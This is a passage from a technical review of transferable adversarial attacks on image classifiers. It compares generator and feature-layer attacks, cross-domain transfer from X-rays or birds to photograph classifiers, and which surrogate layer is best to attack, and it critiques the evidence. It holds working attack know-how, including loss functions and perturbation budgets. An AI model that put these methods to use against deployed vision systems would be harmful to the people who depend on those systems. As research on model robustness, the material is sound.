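The 99% fooling rate also came from an ImageNet surrogate with nearly the same design as its victim. Changing the victim to ResNet-152, still trained on ImageNet, cuts the rate to about half. The generator's training images, whether paintings, comics or photographs, matter much less. The set-up is still called "cross-domain". Wang and colleagues' 2026 review describes the method as training in a source domain such as paintings and attacking ImageNet, but does not mention the surrogate's training data.

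With the X-ray surrogate and X-ray training images, the attack on ResNet-50 beats noise by only 4 points. ResNet-50's accuracy is 70.7% under noise and 67.7% under attack. Training the generator on comics instead, with the same surrogate, raises the margin over noise to nearly 16 points and lowers accuracy to 59.3%. Naseer and colleagues note that X-rays contain little texture, which ImageNet networks rely on heavily. The surrogate's features therefore don't fully explain the damage, since the generator also has to train on images from which it can learn to exploit them.

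The last row of the table is odd because the ImageNet DenseNet-121 was the hardest of the three victims to fool, even though the X-ray surrogate has the same architecture. The pattern is similar at larger budgets. At a budget of 16, the X-ray-trained generator fooled ResNet-50 on 34.5% of images, compared with 25.8% for noise and 51.8% for the comics-trained generator. Attacks trained on X-rays therefore do some damage on photographs, but only modestly more than Gaussian noise, which is a lenient control.

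### Training a generator against internal features

Zhang and colleagues reversed the direction, starting from ImageNet and attacking other domains. They reasoned that a loss on the surrogate's last layer ties the generator to ImageNet's labels. Citing Yosinski and colleagues, they attacked an intermediate layer instead, which they chose by trial. Their generator has the same architecture as the one Naseer and colleagues used and trains for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, without labels. Its loss is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's activations at layer *L* on the perturbed and clean image, which training makes as small as possible:

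$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{f_L(x')\cdot f_L(x)}{\lVert f_L(x')\rVert\,\lVert f_L(x)\rVert}$$

Here *θ* stands for the generator's weights and *f*<sub>L</sub> for the activations. The cosine doesn't depend on the overall strength of the activations, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. To lower it, the generator has to change which units respond. In VGG-16 the attacked layer, Maxpool.3, comes after a rectifier, so its activations are never negative and the cosine can't go below zero. It reaches zero only when no unit responds to both the clean image and the perturbed one.

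Two optional additions aim to narrow the gap between domains. *Random normalisation* imitates datasets with a different brightness and contrast. Before the surrogate sees the clean and perturbed image, both go through

$$\mathrm{RN}(x)=\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation normally used for ImageNet, and *μ*′ and *σ*′ are random numbers centred on 0.50 and 0.75, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1. As *σ* is about 0.225, the typical result has only 30% of the original contrast. Common forms of data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) didn't have the same benefit. With a VGG-19 surrogate, average accuracy after attack on birds, cars and aircraft was 58.7% for the basic attack, 62.3% with augmentation and 47.8% with random normalisation.

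The *attention variant* deals with feature maps that respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar image. It averages the *C* maps at the attacked layer,

$$A_L=\frac{1}{C}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{C} f_L^{(i)}(x)\right|$$

and multiplies the activations by this average, position by position, before computing the cosine. Positions where many maps respond strongly, typically on the object, then count for more than the background.

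### Damage by domain

The next table shows the results of the basic attack with a VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 contain everyday objects, and SVHN contains house-number digits. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are averages over three victims with different architectures. Zhang and colleagues report no noise baseline, so the last column shows results for projected gradient descent (PGD) with the same budget. PGD is a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps on the surrogate's output.

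| Victim's domain | Image width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack | Points lost | Points lost to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 93.8% | 57.4% | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 74.3% | 22.5% | 51.8 | 26.3 |
| STL-10 | 96 | 77.6% | 69.5% | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| SVHN | 32 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Birds (200 species) | 448 | 86.9% | 47.9% | 39.0 | 6.6 |
| Cars (196 models) | 448 | 93.6% | 59.9% | 33.7 | 4.6 |
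| Aircraft (100 models) | 448 | 92.1% | 45.4% | 46.7 | 8.4 |

Random variation in training the generator doesn't explain these differences. Over five repeat runs, the standard deviation of accuracy after attack was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.3 on SVHN, and 1.9 on the one aircraft victim model that the team retested.

Similarity of subject doesn't explain these differences either. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both show common animals and vehicles, but one victim lost 36 points and the other 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that image resolution and the victims' input normalisation affect transfer. Those may matter when comparing birds with CIFAR-10, but SVHN images are as small as CIFAR images, and the victims for all four small-image datasets use the same normalisation. Some victims are also more fragile. The CIFAR-100 network lost 26 points to PGD, a weak attack in this setting, so much of its 52-point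 loss may have little to do with shared features.

Architecture also affects how much damage an attack does. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* that the CIFAR victims resemble VGG networks. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where the basic attack left 57.4% accuracy with a VGG-16 surrogate, 65.5% with ResNet-152 and 72.0% with DenseNet-169. On birds, cars and aircraft the order was reversed, with average accuracies of 51.1%, 47.1% and 29.2% for the same three surrogates.

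Training one generator against four ImageNet surrogates at once gives some idea of how much of the difficulty comes from architecture. If the main obstacle is the peculiarities of one surrogate, using several should help a lot. With four surrogates instead of one, accuracy after attack fell from 53.0% to 29.2% on a SENet-154 bird classifier, with similar drops for aircraft and cars. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%. On SVHN it fell from 90.4% to 85.9%, which suggests that attacks on house numbers need something more ImageNet networks can't supply.

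Zhang and colleagues also tested the generator of Naseer and colleagues with and without a three-pixel-wide blur applied to its output before clipping. With a VGG-16 surrogate, CIFAR-10 accuracy after attack was 66.4% without the blur and 86.7% with it, so most of the damage depended on very fine patterns. This would be expected if the attack works through small filters near the input, but fine patterns could also disrupt later layers that respond to texture. On bird images the blur made little difference, with a ResNet-50 victim's accuracy at 69.7% without it and 70.2% with it.

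### Do internal features cross domains better than outputs?

The results for ResNet-50 victims can be compared fairly directly across domains, because Zhang and colleagues used the same VGG-16 surrogate to attack them in four domains. The table shows the accuracy lost in percentage points.

| Attack | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (surrogate's output) | 29.1 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
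| Generator of Naseer and colleagues (surrogate's output) | 38.3 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Basic attack of Zhang and colleagues (Maxpool.3) | 49.3 | 54.6 | 54.7 | 63.3 |

PGD loses about three quarters of its effect outside ImageNet, and the output-based generator loses about half. The feature-based generator does slightly more damage in the new domains than on ImageNet. This is the best evidence so far for the idea that Zhang and colleagues took from Yosinski and colleagues. The two generators have the same architecture and differ mainly in their loss function.

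This result is also suspiciously good, because one would expect attacks to lose at least some effectiveness in a new domain. The victim models may not have been independent of ImageNet, for example because they started from pretrained ImageNet weights.

The feature-based generator's advantage shrinks in other domains. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 57.4%, compared with 66.4% for the output-based generator. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, the output-based generator was stronger on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 67.8%, compared with 72.0% for the feature-based one.

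#### Starting from birds

Zhang and colleagues also trained generators against a ResNet-50 bird classifier, using 5,794 bird photographs. The basic attack lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet networks from 74.2% to 44.2%, so features learned from birds were useful for attacking networks that recognise many other kinds of object. The attack did less damage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.6%, and on SVHN, where it fell from 96.0% to 91.7%.

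The team concluded that attackers need a large and varied dataset such as ImageNet. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show whether the surrogate's narrow training or the generator's small training set was to blame, because both changed at once. The comparison with X-rays suggests that the generator's training images can have a large effect.

Attacking features no longer helped much, which is a bigger problem for the early-layer explanation. With the bird surrogate, the output-based generator left accuracy at 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and 54.8% on CIFAR-100, while the feature-based one left it at 82.6% and 54.6%. If the intermediate layers of a bird network held features that any photograph classifier uses, disrupting them should have lowered accuracy by a clearer margin than disrupting the network's choice of bird species.

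### Victims trained from scratch

In *CDTA* (AAAI 2023), Li, Wu and colleagues trained all their victim models from random weights, using four architectures on each of four datasets: comic-book pages, flowers, 400 bird species and food. The surrogates were trained on ImageNet, so inherited weights could not explain any transfer of attacks to the victims.

They also proposed a different surrogate. An ordinary classifier has to keep whatever separates ImageNet's 1,000 labels and can discard the rest. They wanted features without that bias, and turned to *self-supervised* training, which uses no labels. The method they built on, SimSiam, makes two random variations of the same photograph and trains a ResNet-50 to give both similar outputs. Li and colleagues made two changes:

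- They removed variations that mainly affect colour, such as conversion to greyscale, because they thought these upset the balance between the network's use of shape and of texture.
- They added a step in front of the network that discards fine detail from the image. It computes the image's spatial frequencies, removes the high ones and converts the rest back into pixels. The step is there only during training.

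The attack uses no generator. It takes 30 gradient steps per image to maximise a loss that covers several layers *l* and the final output *h*:

$$\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert}\;-\;\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *δ* is the perturbation. The sum is the total relative change in activations over the first three groups of layers, a measure taken from Inkawhich and colleagues' attack. The cosine term pushes the output in a new direction. At each step the attack also resizes, crops or pads the image at random and smooths the update with a 15 by 15 blur.

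The table gives attack success rates at a budget of 16, averaged over the four victims in each domain. The last three columns compare surrogates trained in different ways.

| Victim's domain | Generator of Naseer and colleagues | Best variant of Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary classifier | Plain SimSiam | Modified SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | 74.4% | 67.6% | 66.6% | 26.1% | 83.8% |
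| Flowers | 21.3% | 19.0% | 11.3% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
| Birds | 57.4% | 42.5% | 64.8% | 17.8% | 81.6% |
| Food | 88.5% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 40.9% | 94.2% |

High success rates are possible without shared weights. But the generator trained on the surrogate's output beat the one trained on internal features in all four domains, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on birds, cars and aircraft. One would expect this reversal if the feature-based attack had done better in their tests because the victims had ImageNet weights. However, Li and colleagues used generators released by the original teams, blurred the generators' output and allowed a larger budget, and any of these could have changed the ranking.

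The results for the three surrogates are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the early-layer explanation. All three learned from ImageNet photographs, so each should have acquired the usual general features. Yet attacks on birds succeeded 18% of the time with plain SimSiam, 65% with an ordinary classifier and 82% with the modified SimSiam. The improvement came from the two changes to SimSiam's training rather than from dropping the labels, since plain SimSiam also trained without labels. Li and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

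The domains again differ widely. Flowers were by far the hardest target, with success rates of 15.8% on ResNet-34 and 40.0% on VGG-16, even though they are photographs of natural objects, much like part of ImageNet. Comics, which look much less like ImageNet, were far easier. The paper gives neither a noise baseline nor the victim models' clean accuracy, so it's hard to say how much of the difference arises because some victim models are more fragile than others. Results from a basic momentum-based gradient attack, which succeeded on 44.7% of food images but 16.8% of flowers, suggest that fragility explains much of it.

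### Stronger attacks since 2024

Later papers mostly reuse the bird, car and aircraft victim models, with an ImageNet VGG-16 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 10. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) keeps the cosine loss of Zhang and colleagues and adds a second loss based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. The second loss pushes the perturbed image away from the text for its true class and towards the text for an unrelated class.

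Zhang and colleagues' generator reduced accuracy from 90.8% on clean images to 78.8% at a perturbation budget of 6, 65.0% at 8, and 51.1% at 10. Cutting the budget by 40%, from 10 to 6, removed about 70% of the damage, so results at different budgets aren't comparable.

#### One feature map at a time

*NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined an earlier feature-based generator, by Nakka and Salzmann (2021), that maximises the distance between clean and perturbed activations at one middle layer of VGG-16. Of the 512 feature maps in that layer, 424 were largely unaffected. The few that changed the most all responded to circular textures, and the generator put much the same circular pattern on every image, as did the generator of Zhang and colleagues. Success therefore depended on how strongly the victim model reacted to circles.

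NAT, short for Neuron Attack for Transferability, trains a separate generator for each map (the "neuron" in the name). For map *j*, the generator maximises

$$\big\lVert f_l^{\,j}(x)-f_l^{\,j}(x')\big\rVert_2^2$$

at the same middle layer, number 18 in the software's count. Training 512 generators in full would have been too expensive, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet. They kept the 40 that worked best against a separate ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, and trained those on all the images. The resulting patterns look quite different from one another.

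The table shows the average accuracy of the nine bird, car and aircraft victim models after a single attempt. The last figure comes from Nakka and Alahi. The others come from Yang and colleagues, who retrained the earlier attacks under the same conditions.

| Attack | Year | What it disrupts in VGG-16 | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.8% |
| Naseer and colleagues | 2019 | Output | 69.9% |
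| Nakka and Salzmann | 2021 | Distance at a middle layer | 49.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, basic attack | 2022 | Cosine at Maxpool.3 | 51.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2024 | The same, plus CLIP's features | 43.9% |
| NAT | 2025 | One feature map at a middle layer | 40.9% |

If the attacker can try ten of NAT's generators and needs only one to succeed, accuracy drops to 18.0%, and with all 40 it drops to 12.4%. These figures are not comparable with the rest of the table, because the attacker has to see the victim model's prediction after every attempt and any varied set of perturbations would do better with more tries. Choosing the 40 generators by their success against VGG-16 itself, with no extra network, worked nearly as well.

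The single-attempt gains since 2022 are smaller than the gain from choosing a better surrogate. Zhang and colleagues had already reduced average accuracy on these victims to 20.8% by using DenseNet-169 as the surrogate with the attention variant. NAT's gain also varies by victim. On the SENet-154 victim for aircraft, NAT left 35.2% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for the attack by Zhang and colleagues. On the ResNet-50 victim, NAT was slightly weaker, leaving 30.6% instead of 28.9%.

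Nakka and Alahi also attacked 41 ImageNet networks. With one attempt, NAT fooled 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, but seven vision transformers on 25.0%. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, whereas a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. These transformers had learned the same 1,000 labels as the surrogate, yet NAT fooled them much less often than it fooled convolutional networks that had learned to recognise birds or aircraft. How a network processes pixels may thus affect these attacks more than what it has learned to recognise.

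#### Transformer surrogates

The dSVA attack, by Wu and colleagues, instead uses vision transformers as surrogates. It trains a generator against two of them at once, DINO and MAE, both trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO learned to give matching outputs for different views of an image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. According to Wu and colleagues, DINO mainly captures overall shape and MAE mainly captures local texture.

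A transformer computes a *query* and a *key* for each patch, and compares the patch's query with other patches' keys to determine how much it attends to them. The generator minimises the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed keys in DINO's next-to-last layer, and between clean and perturbed queries in MAE's. It gives extra weight to the patches that the transformer attends to most.

The fooling rates below are from Wu and colleagues, all at a perturbation budget of 10. The figures for birds, cars and aircraft are again averages over three convolutional victim models.

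| Victim's domain | dSVA (DINO and MAE) | Zhang and colleagues, DenseNet-169 surrogate | Zhang and colleagues, VGG-19 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 75.3% | 65.0% | 50.6% |
| Cars | 55.4% | 65.3% | 45.9% |
| Aircraft | 78.7% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.6% | 22.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% |
| STL-10 | 11.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| SVHN | 8.8% | 12.8% | 6.4% |

On average, dSVA fooled the nine bird, car and aircraft victims on 69.8% of images, and the DenseNet-169 version of the 2022 attack fooled them on 68.0%. None of the attacks or variants that Wu and colleagues tested fooled the house-number or STL-10 victim on more than 13% of images, and the researchers give no noise baseline for comparison.

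dSVA is a useful test of the early-layer explanation because its surrogates have no stack of convolutional filters and it attacks a layer close to their output. Averaged over the bird, car and aircraft victims, which are all convolutional, it did about as much damage as the DenseNet-169 version of the 2022 attack, though it did much less than the VGG-19 version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet photographs it fooled a convolutional ResNet-50 81.7% of the time, whereas attacks in the opposite direction, from convolutional surrogates to transformers, were mostly weak. An explanation based only on similar early filters in convolutional networks doesn't predict that dSVA would transfer to them. A broader explanation might, if transformers and convolutional networks both depend on the same textures and shapes in photographs, whichever layers detect them.

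## Which layer of the surrogate is best to attack

Experimenters who attack a surrogate's internal features choose which layer to disturb, and they can test the early-layer explanation directly by changing that layer while keeping everything else fixed. If attacks cross domains only because separately trained networks share early features, attacking the earliest layers should work best, and transfer should weaken as the attacked layer moves towards the output. In most experiments, the best layer to attack has been much deeper.

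That result alone doesn't rule out shared early features, because a small perturbation may not change them enough. A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 adds up 27 weighted values (3 by 3 pixels in three colours). A unit in the eighth convolutional layer depends on a patch of 60 by 60 pixels, or 10,800 values, so many tiny changes can combine into a large one. The best layer to attack could be a compromise between how widely other networks share its features and how much a small perturbation can change them.

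### "Low-level" and "mid-level" layers

Researchers use "low-level" and "mid-level" for overlapping parts of a network. In VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues attack Maxpool.3, which they call "low-level". The next layer is conv4-1, the eighth of 13 convolutions, which Nakka and Salzmann call mid-level in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021). Nakka and Alahi use both terms, describing their attack on the same layer as one on "low-level concepts" at a "mid-layer".

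Similar layer names in ResNet-152 may refer to very different depths. Zhang and colleagues attack the output of Conv3_8, which comes after 34 of the network's 151 convolutions. Nakka and Salzmann attack "layer3". If that name has its usual meaning in PyTorch, the layer's output comes after 142 of the 151. Counting convolutions is therefore a better way to compare experiments than matching layer names.

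### Changing the layer and the victim's domain

Zhang and colleagues trained generators against shallow, middle and deep layers of four ImageNet networks, then averaged the accuracy after attack within each of three groups of victims: coarse-grained ones (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and house numbers), fine-grained ones (birds, cars and aircraft) and ImageNet networks.

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking the shallow layer Conv2_3 worked best against the coarse-grained victims, and attacking the middle layer Conv3_8 worked best against the fine-grained ones. Within ImageNet, attacks on deep layers such as Conv5_3 transferred best. The team concluded that networks from different domains have more in common in their low-level features than in their high-level ones, which depend more on the domain. The paper shows these results only as a graph.

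The early-layer explanation predicts this shift towards the input when the domain changes. But even the shallowest of the best layers, Conv2_3, follows ten convolutions, so it is well past the simple edge and colour filters of the first layer. Image size may also explain part of the shift, because most of the coarse-grained images are tiny. Shallow layers respond to small patterns, and a tiny image has little room for anything larger.

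### A generator trained on mid-level features

Nakka and Salzmann chose their layer by looking at what filters respond to in several networks. Filters near the input responded to colours and edges, and those near the output to whole objects. Filters in the middle responded to textures, and these looked similar across architectures, datasets and tasks. Their generator maximises the squared distance between the clean and perturbed activations at one such layer *l*:

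$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}} = \lVert f_l(x) - f_l(x') \rVert_F^2$$

Unlike the cosine loss of Zhang and colleagues, this *feature-separation loss* depends on the strength of the activations. If two units have clean activations of 3 and 4, doubling both gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine at 1. A generator can thus succeed by greatly strengthening a few feature maps, which is largely what happened in practice.

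The team tried about five blocks of layers in each surrogate, and the best block was the same whichever victim they attacked. They report that attacks on the top layers work well against the surrogate but transfer badly, and that attacks on the initial layers need large perturbations. A generator they trained to disturb the initial layers, whose filters respond to horizontal and vertical stripes, needed a larger perturbation budget than usual. The paper's main text gives no figures for the layers they rejected.

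This doesn't fit the early-layer explanation well, because striped edge filters are the features that separately trained networks are most likely to share. It does fit the idea of a compromise. Attacking these filters may fail because a budget of 10 barely changes their responses, rather than because the victim lacks them.

#### From ImageNet to X-rays and back

The next table compares this attack with the output-based generator of Naseer and colleagues. It shows fooling rates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 10, averaged over victims. For ImageNet surrogates, each figure is an average over 20 surrogate-victim pairs, excluding attacks on the surrogate itself. The paper's own averages for the second, third and fourth rows include those attacks, so they are higher.

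| Surrogate's training | Generator's training images | Output-based attack | Mid-level attack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.5% | 86.8% | 10.3 |
| ImageNet | Comics | 75.8% | 88.6% | 12.8 |
| ImageNet | Paintings | 71.3% | 85.0% | 13.7 |
| ImageNet | Chest X-rays | 37.2% | 56.7% | 19.5 |
| Chest X-rays | Comics | 51.9% | 70.3% | 18.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Paintings | 57.5% | 70.7% | 13.2 |
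| Chest X-rays | Chest X-rays | 34.5% | 60.4% | 25.9 |

The last row is the hardest test, since neither the surrogate nor the generator was trained on photographs. The output-based attack scores 42 points lower than in the first row, and the mid-level attack 26 points lower. Against a ResNet-152 victim, the output-based attack fooled only 23.7% of images, about what Gaussian noise achieves on similar victims, while the mid-level attack fooled 49.5%. So earlier attacks from X-rays did poorly partly because of their choice of loss, and an X-ray network's internal features can be quite useful for attacking photograph classifiers.

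This is good evidence for shared features, but the comparison changes the loss function as well as the layer. X-ray classifiers also often start from ImageNet weights, so some of the shared features may be inherited.

The kind of image the generator trains on matters more than the number of images. With the X-ray surrogate, 10,000 comics gave a fooling rate of 69.0% and 40,000 gave 70.3%, while 10,000 X-rays gave 60.4%. In a separate test with ImageNet photographs, the attacks stopped improving at about 5,000 images. The generator for Zhang and colleagues' bird surrogate trained on 5,794 photographs, so its weak results on CIFAR-10 and house numbers probably have more to do with the narrow subject than with the small number of images.

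Nakka and Salzmann also found that the filters their attack disturbed most in VGG-16 and SqueezeNet responded to similar-looking patterns, and that the same patterns appeared in the perturbations. But two hardened networks resisted the attack. With a budget of 16, it raised the error of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by only 3.3 points and that of a network with built-in feature denoising by 7.1. These networks presumably still rely on edges and textures, so having such features can't be enough to make a network vulnerable.

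#### Attacks on object detectors

The same generators, trained against classifiers, also reduce the accuracy of object detectors. Nakka and Salzmann attacked four versions of SSD, a detector that uses a classification network as its backbone. They used 4,952 images from the PASCAL VOC dataset and a perturbation budget of 16, and measured mean average precision, which scores the accuracy of boxes and labels together from 0 to 100.

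| Generator's training images | Clean images | Output-based attack | Mid-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Comics | 62.7 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Paintings | 62.7 | 19.8 | 10.5 |

The mid-level attack lowers the score more on average, but the output-based attack produces most of the same drop. With a VGG-16 surrogate and ImageNet photographs, the output-based attack was slightly stronger, leaving a score of 9.7, compared with 10.2 for the mid-level attack.

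A detector has no output layer corresponding to the classifier's, so the output-based perturbations must disturb earlier layers. Every perturbation passes through all the layers, and the "attacked layer" is only where the attacker measures success. Experiments that vary this layer therefore show which objective produces transferable perturbations, but they can't by themselves show which features cause the victim model to fail.

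#### How later attacks choose a layer

Recent generator attacks mostly reuse these choices. Nakka and Alahi kept conv4-1, and *AIM* (2025), which guides its generator with an additional image, kept the layers chosen by Zhang and colleagues. Nakka and Alahi point out that both original teams needed at least one extra network to find the best layer, so the choice depends partly on which networks those teams had.

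An attack can work well within a single domain without targeting features. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the two generator attacks with the highest success rates on standard convolutional networks were the feature-separation attack and the output-based attack of Naseer and colleagues.

### Layer comparisons within one domain

Other teams have tested the choice of attacked layer at finer intervals, but they used surrogates and victims trained on the same images and labels. Their results show whether depth matters within a single domain, but not which features transfer across domains. The single-domain comparison is still needed to interpret the results above.

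#### Copying another image's activations

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested a targeted attack that makes the image's activations at one layer resemble those of an image from the target class. It takes ten gradient steps to reduce the distance

$$\lVert f_l(x_{\text{target}}) - f_l(x') \rVert_2$$

The table shows results for attacks on a ResNet-50 victim, using a budget of about 18. "Error" is the share of images the victim misclassifies, and "targeted" is the share it gives the chosen label. The comparison is with the best output-based attack.

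| Dataset | Surrogate | Best layers | Error, output-based | Error, best layer | Targeted, output-based | Targeted, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | Deep | 84.1% | 91.5% | 42.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | Middle | 76.2% | 80.8% | 37.7% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | Early and middle | 47.8% | 80.6% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The best depth to attack in DenseNet-121 changed with the dataset, so it doesn't depend on architecture alone. For CIFAR-10, the best layers were ones where images of different classes had clearly different activations. No layer of the ImageNet network separated the classes well, and there the attack caused many errors but almost never produced the label the attacker chose. The researchers describe this evidence as inconclusive.

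Within each dataset, the curve of attack success against layer depth had the same shape for every victim tested. An attacker can therefore choose a layer by testing on a spare network, then use that layer to attack the real victim. The shared shape also suggests that the best layer depends mainly on the surrogate, at least when the surrogate and victim share a domain.

#### Improving an existing perturbation

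Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from a finished adversarial image *x*′ and look for a better one, *x*″. At the chosen layer, they record the direction in which the first perturbation moved the activations. They then push as far as possible in that direction by maximising

$$\big(f_l(x'')-f_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_l(x')-f_l(x)\big)$$

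On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 surrogate and a perturbation budget of about 4, the best layer to attack was at the end of the third of four groups, after 13 of 17 convolutions. Attacking it reduced the accuracy of a DenseNet-121 victim to 27.7%, compared with 45.8% for 20 ordinary gradient steps on the output. The best layers in SENet-18 and DenseNet-121 surrogates were at a similar depth. Depth hardly mattered in GoogLeNet, where attacking a layer after two of the nine main modules worked about one percentage point better than attacking one after eight.

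Huang and colleagues explain why transfer usually peaks at a particular layer, and their explanation does not depend on how general the features are. They estimated the best direction for transfer by computing a perturbation to fool four networks at once. In early layers, the starting perturbation moved the activations in a rather different direction from this estimate, but the two directions agreed better with depth. Close to the output, the attack follows the surrogate's own decision boundary too closely. The best layer lies just before the harm from this outweighs the benefit of better agreement.

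They tested the first part by replacing the starting perturbation with the one computed to fool all four networks. Results improved most in the early layers. These layers had therefore looked worse than they were, because the attack had followed a poor direction there. But the new starting perturbation used information about the victims, so the result doesn't show that early layers are a good choice for a real attacker.

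#### Modelling each class at each layer

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, replaced the single target image with a small classifier for each class and layer. This classifier estimates the probability *p* that a set of activations comes from the target class *t*. The strongest version of the attack maximises

$$p\big(t \mid f_l(x+\delta)\big)+\eta\,\frac{\lVert f_l(x+\delta)-f_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_2}$$

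where *η* sets the weight given to moving the activations away from their clean values.

With a perturbation budget of 16 and random targets among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, attacking an intermediate layer of a DenseNet-121 surrogate made ResNet-50 output the chosen label for 30.9% of images, compared with 2.2% for the best output-based attack. The best layer to attack was at the end of the third of the surrogate's four dense blocks.

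Attacks on the earliest layers tested rarely produced the chosen label but did cause many errors. "Early" is relative here, since the first layer tested in ResNet-50 follows 13 of its 49 convolutions. The tests excluded the first eight convolutions of VGG-19 because disturbing those had shown little effect on classification. In untargeted tests, the best loss for DenseNet-121, by a small margin, used no class information and only moved activations away from their clean values. Class information thus helps an attack produce a chosen label but is not necessary for causing errors.

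The team also used the small classifiers to measure how much the attack raised the target class's probability at each layer of the victim. Attacks on early layers had most of their effect in early layers. Attacks on the best layers had a large effect throughout both networks, up to about 80% in the victim for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 surrogates. This is one of the few measurements inside a victim, and it supports the idea of a common disturbance. However, it only tracks resemblance to a target class, so it would miss a general disturbance of edges or textures.

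### Where the best layers are

The table puts the best layers on a common scale by counting convolutions, leaving out those on shortcut connections.

| Experiment | Surrogate | Victim's domain | Convolutions before the attack | Share of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Coarse-grained | 10 of 151 | 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-152 | Fine-grained | 34 of 151 | 23% |
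| Nakka and Salzmann | VGG-16 | Several | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Same as surrogate | 13 of 17 | 76% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | Same as surrogate | 87 of 120 | 73% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Same as surrogate | 37 of 49 | 76% |
| Inkawhich and colleagues | VGG-19 | Same as surrogate | 14 of 16 | 88% |

When the surrogate and victim share a domain, the best layer to attack is often about three quarters of the way through the surrogate. In the two clear cases of attacks on other domains, it is much nearer the input. But both cases use the same surrogate and come from one paper. The attacks in the lower rows also perturb one image at a time, and most are targeted. The best layer may depend on the victim's domain, but confirming this would take a test that changes only that domain and covers every depth.

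### Specific to the task or to the model?

Yosinski and colleagues described features as changing from general to task-specific with depth. In 2020, Inkawhich and colleagues proposed a related change, from features specific to the task and data to features specific to the model. On their account, a network first builds the features the task requires, then processes them in its own way to produce an output. The best layer to attack is the one where the second stage begins.

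The two ideas lead to different predictions about attacks. Yosinski and colleagues used one architecture throughout, so their account gives no reason for late layers to transfer badly between architectures that learned the same labels. It does imply that late layers should become worse targets when the labels change, moving the best layer towards the input. If late features are instead specific to the model, they should transfer badly even when the labels are the same. The best layer should then depend mainly on the surrogate and change little with the victim's domain.

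Comparisons within one domain mostly support Inkawhich and colleagues, because attacks on layers near the output succeed less often even though both networks use the same labels. The results of Zhang and colleagues conflict with this, since deep layers work best within ImageNet and the best layer changes with the domain. An attack on a single image can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate's last layers, but Zhang and colleagues' generator may be unable to because its patterns must work on over a million images.

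The two accounts can also be combined, with features changing from general to task-specific and then to model-specific. Inkawhich and colleagues call their hypothesis an extension of the earlier one. Their main evidence is that the small classifiers' predictions begin to agree much more closely with the surrogate's output just after the best layer. But any network's activations should resemble its output more closely in later layers, whether or not another network has the same features.

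### Surrogates and victims with different labels

In a later experiment that changed the labels directly, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) built two sets of 15 broad classes from ImageNet, A and B (*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*). Ten of the class names appear in both sets, but with different members. For example, the "bird" class includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. The sets share no training images.

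The table shows how well attacks crafted on ResNet-50 surrogates, trained in three ways, transfer to a DenseNet-121 trained on B. Each cell gives the error rate, then the targeted success rate.

| Surrogate's training | Output only | One intermediate layer | Intermediate layer plus output |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, same as victim | 33.5% / 21.4% | 70.9% / 60.8% | 75.6% / 69.4% |
| A, no shared images | 37.8% / 11.7% | 67.7% / 45.8% | 70.2% / 50.1% |
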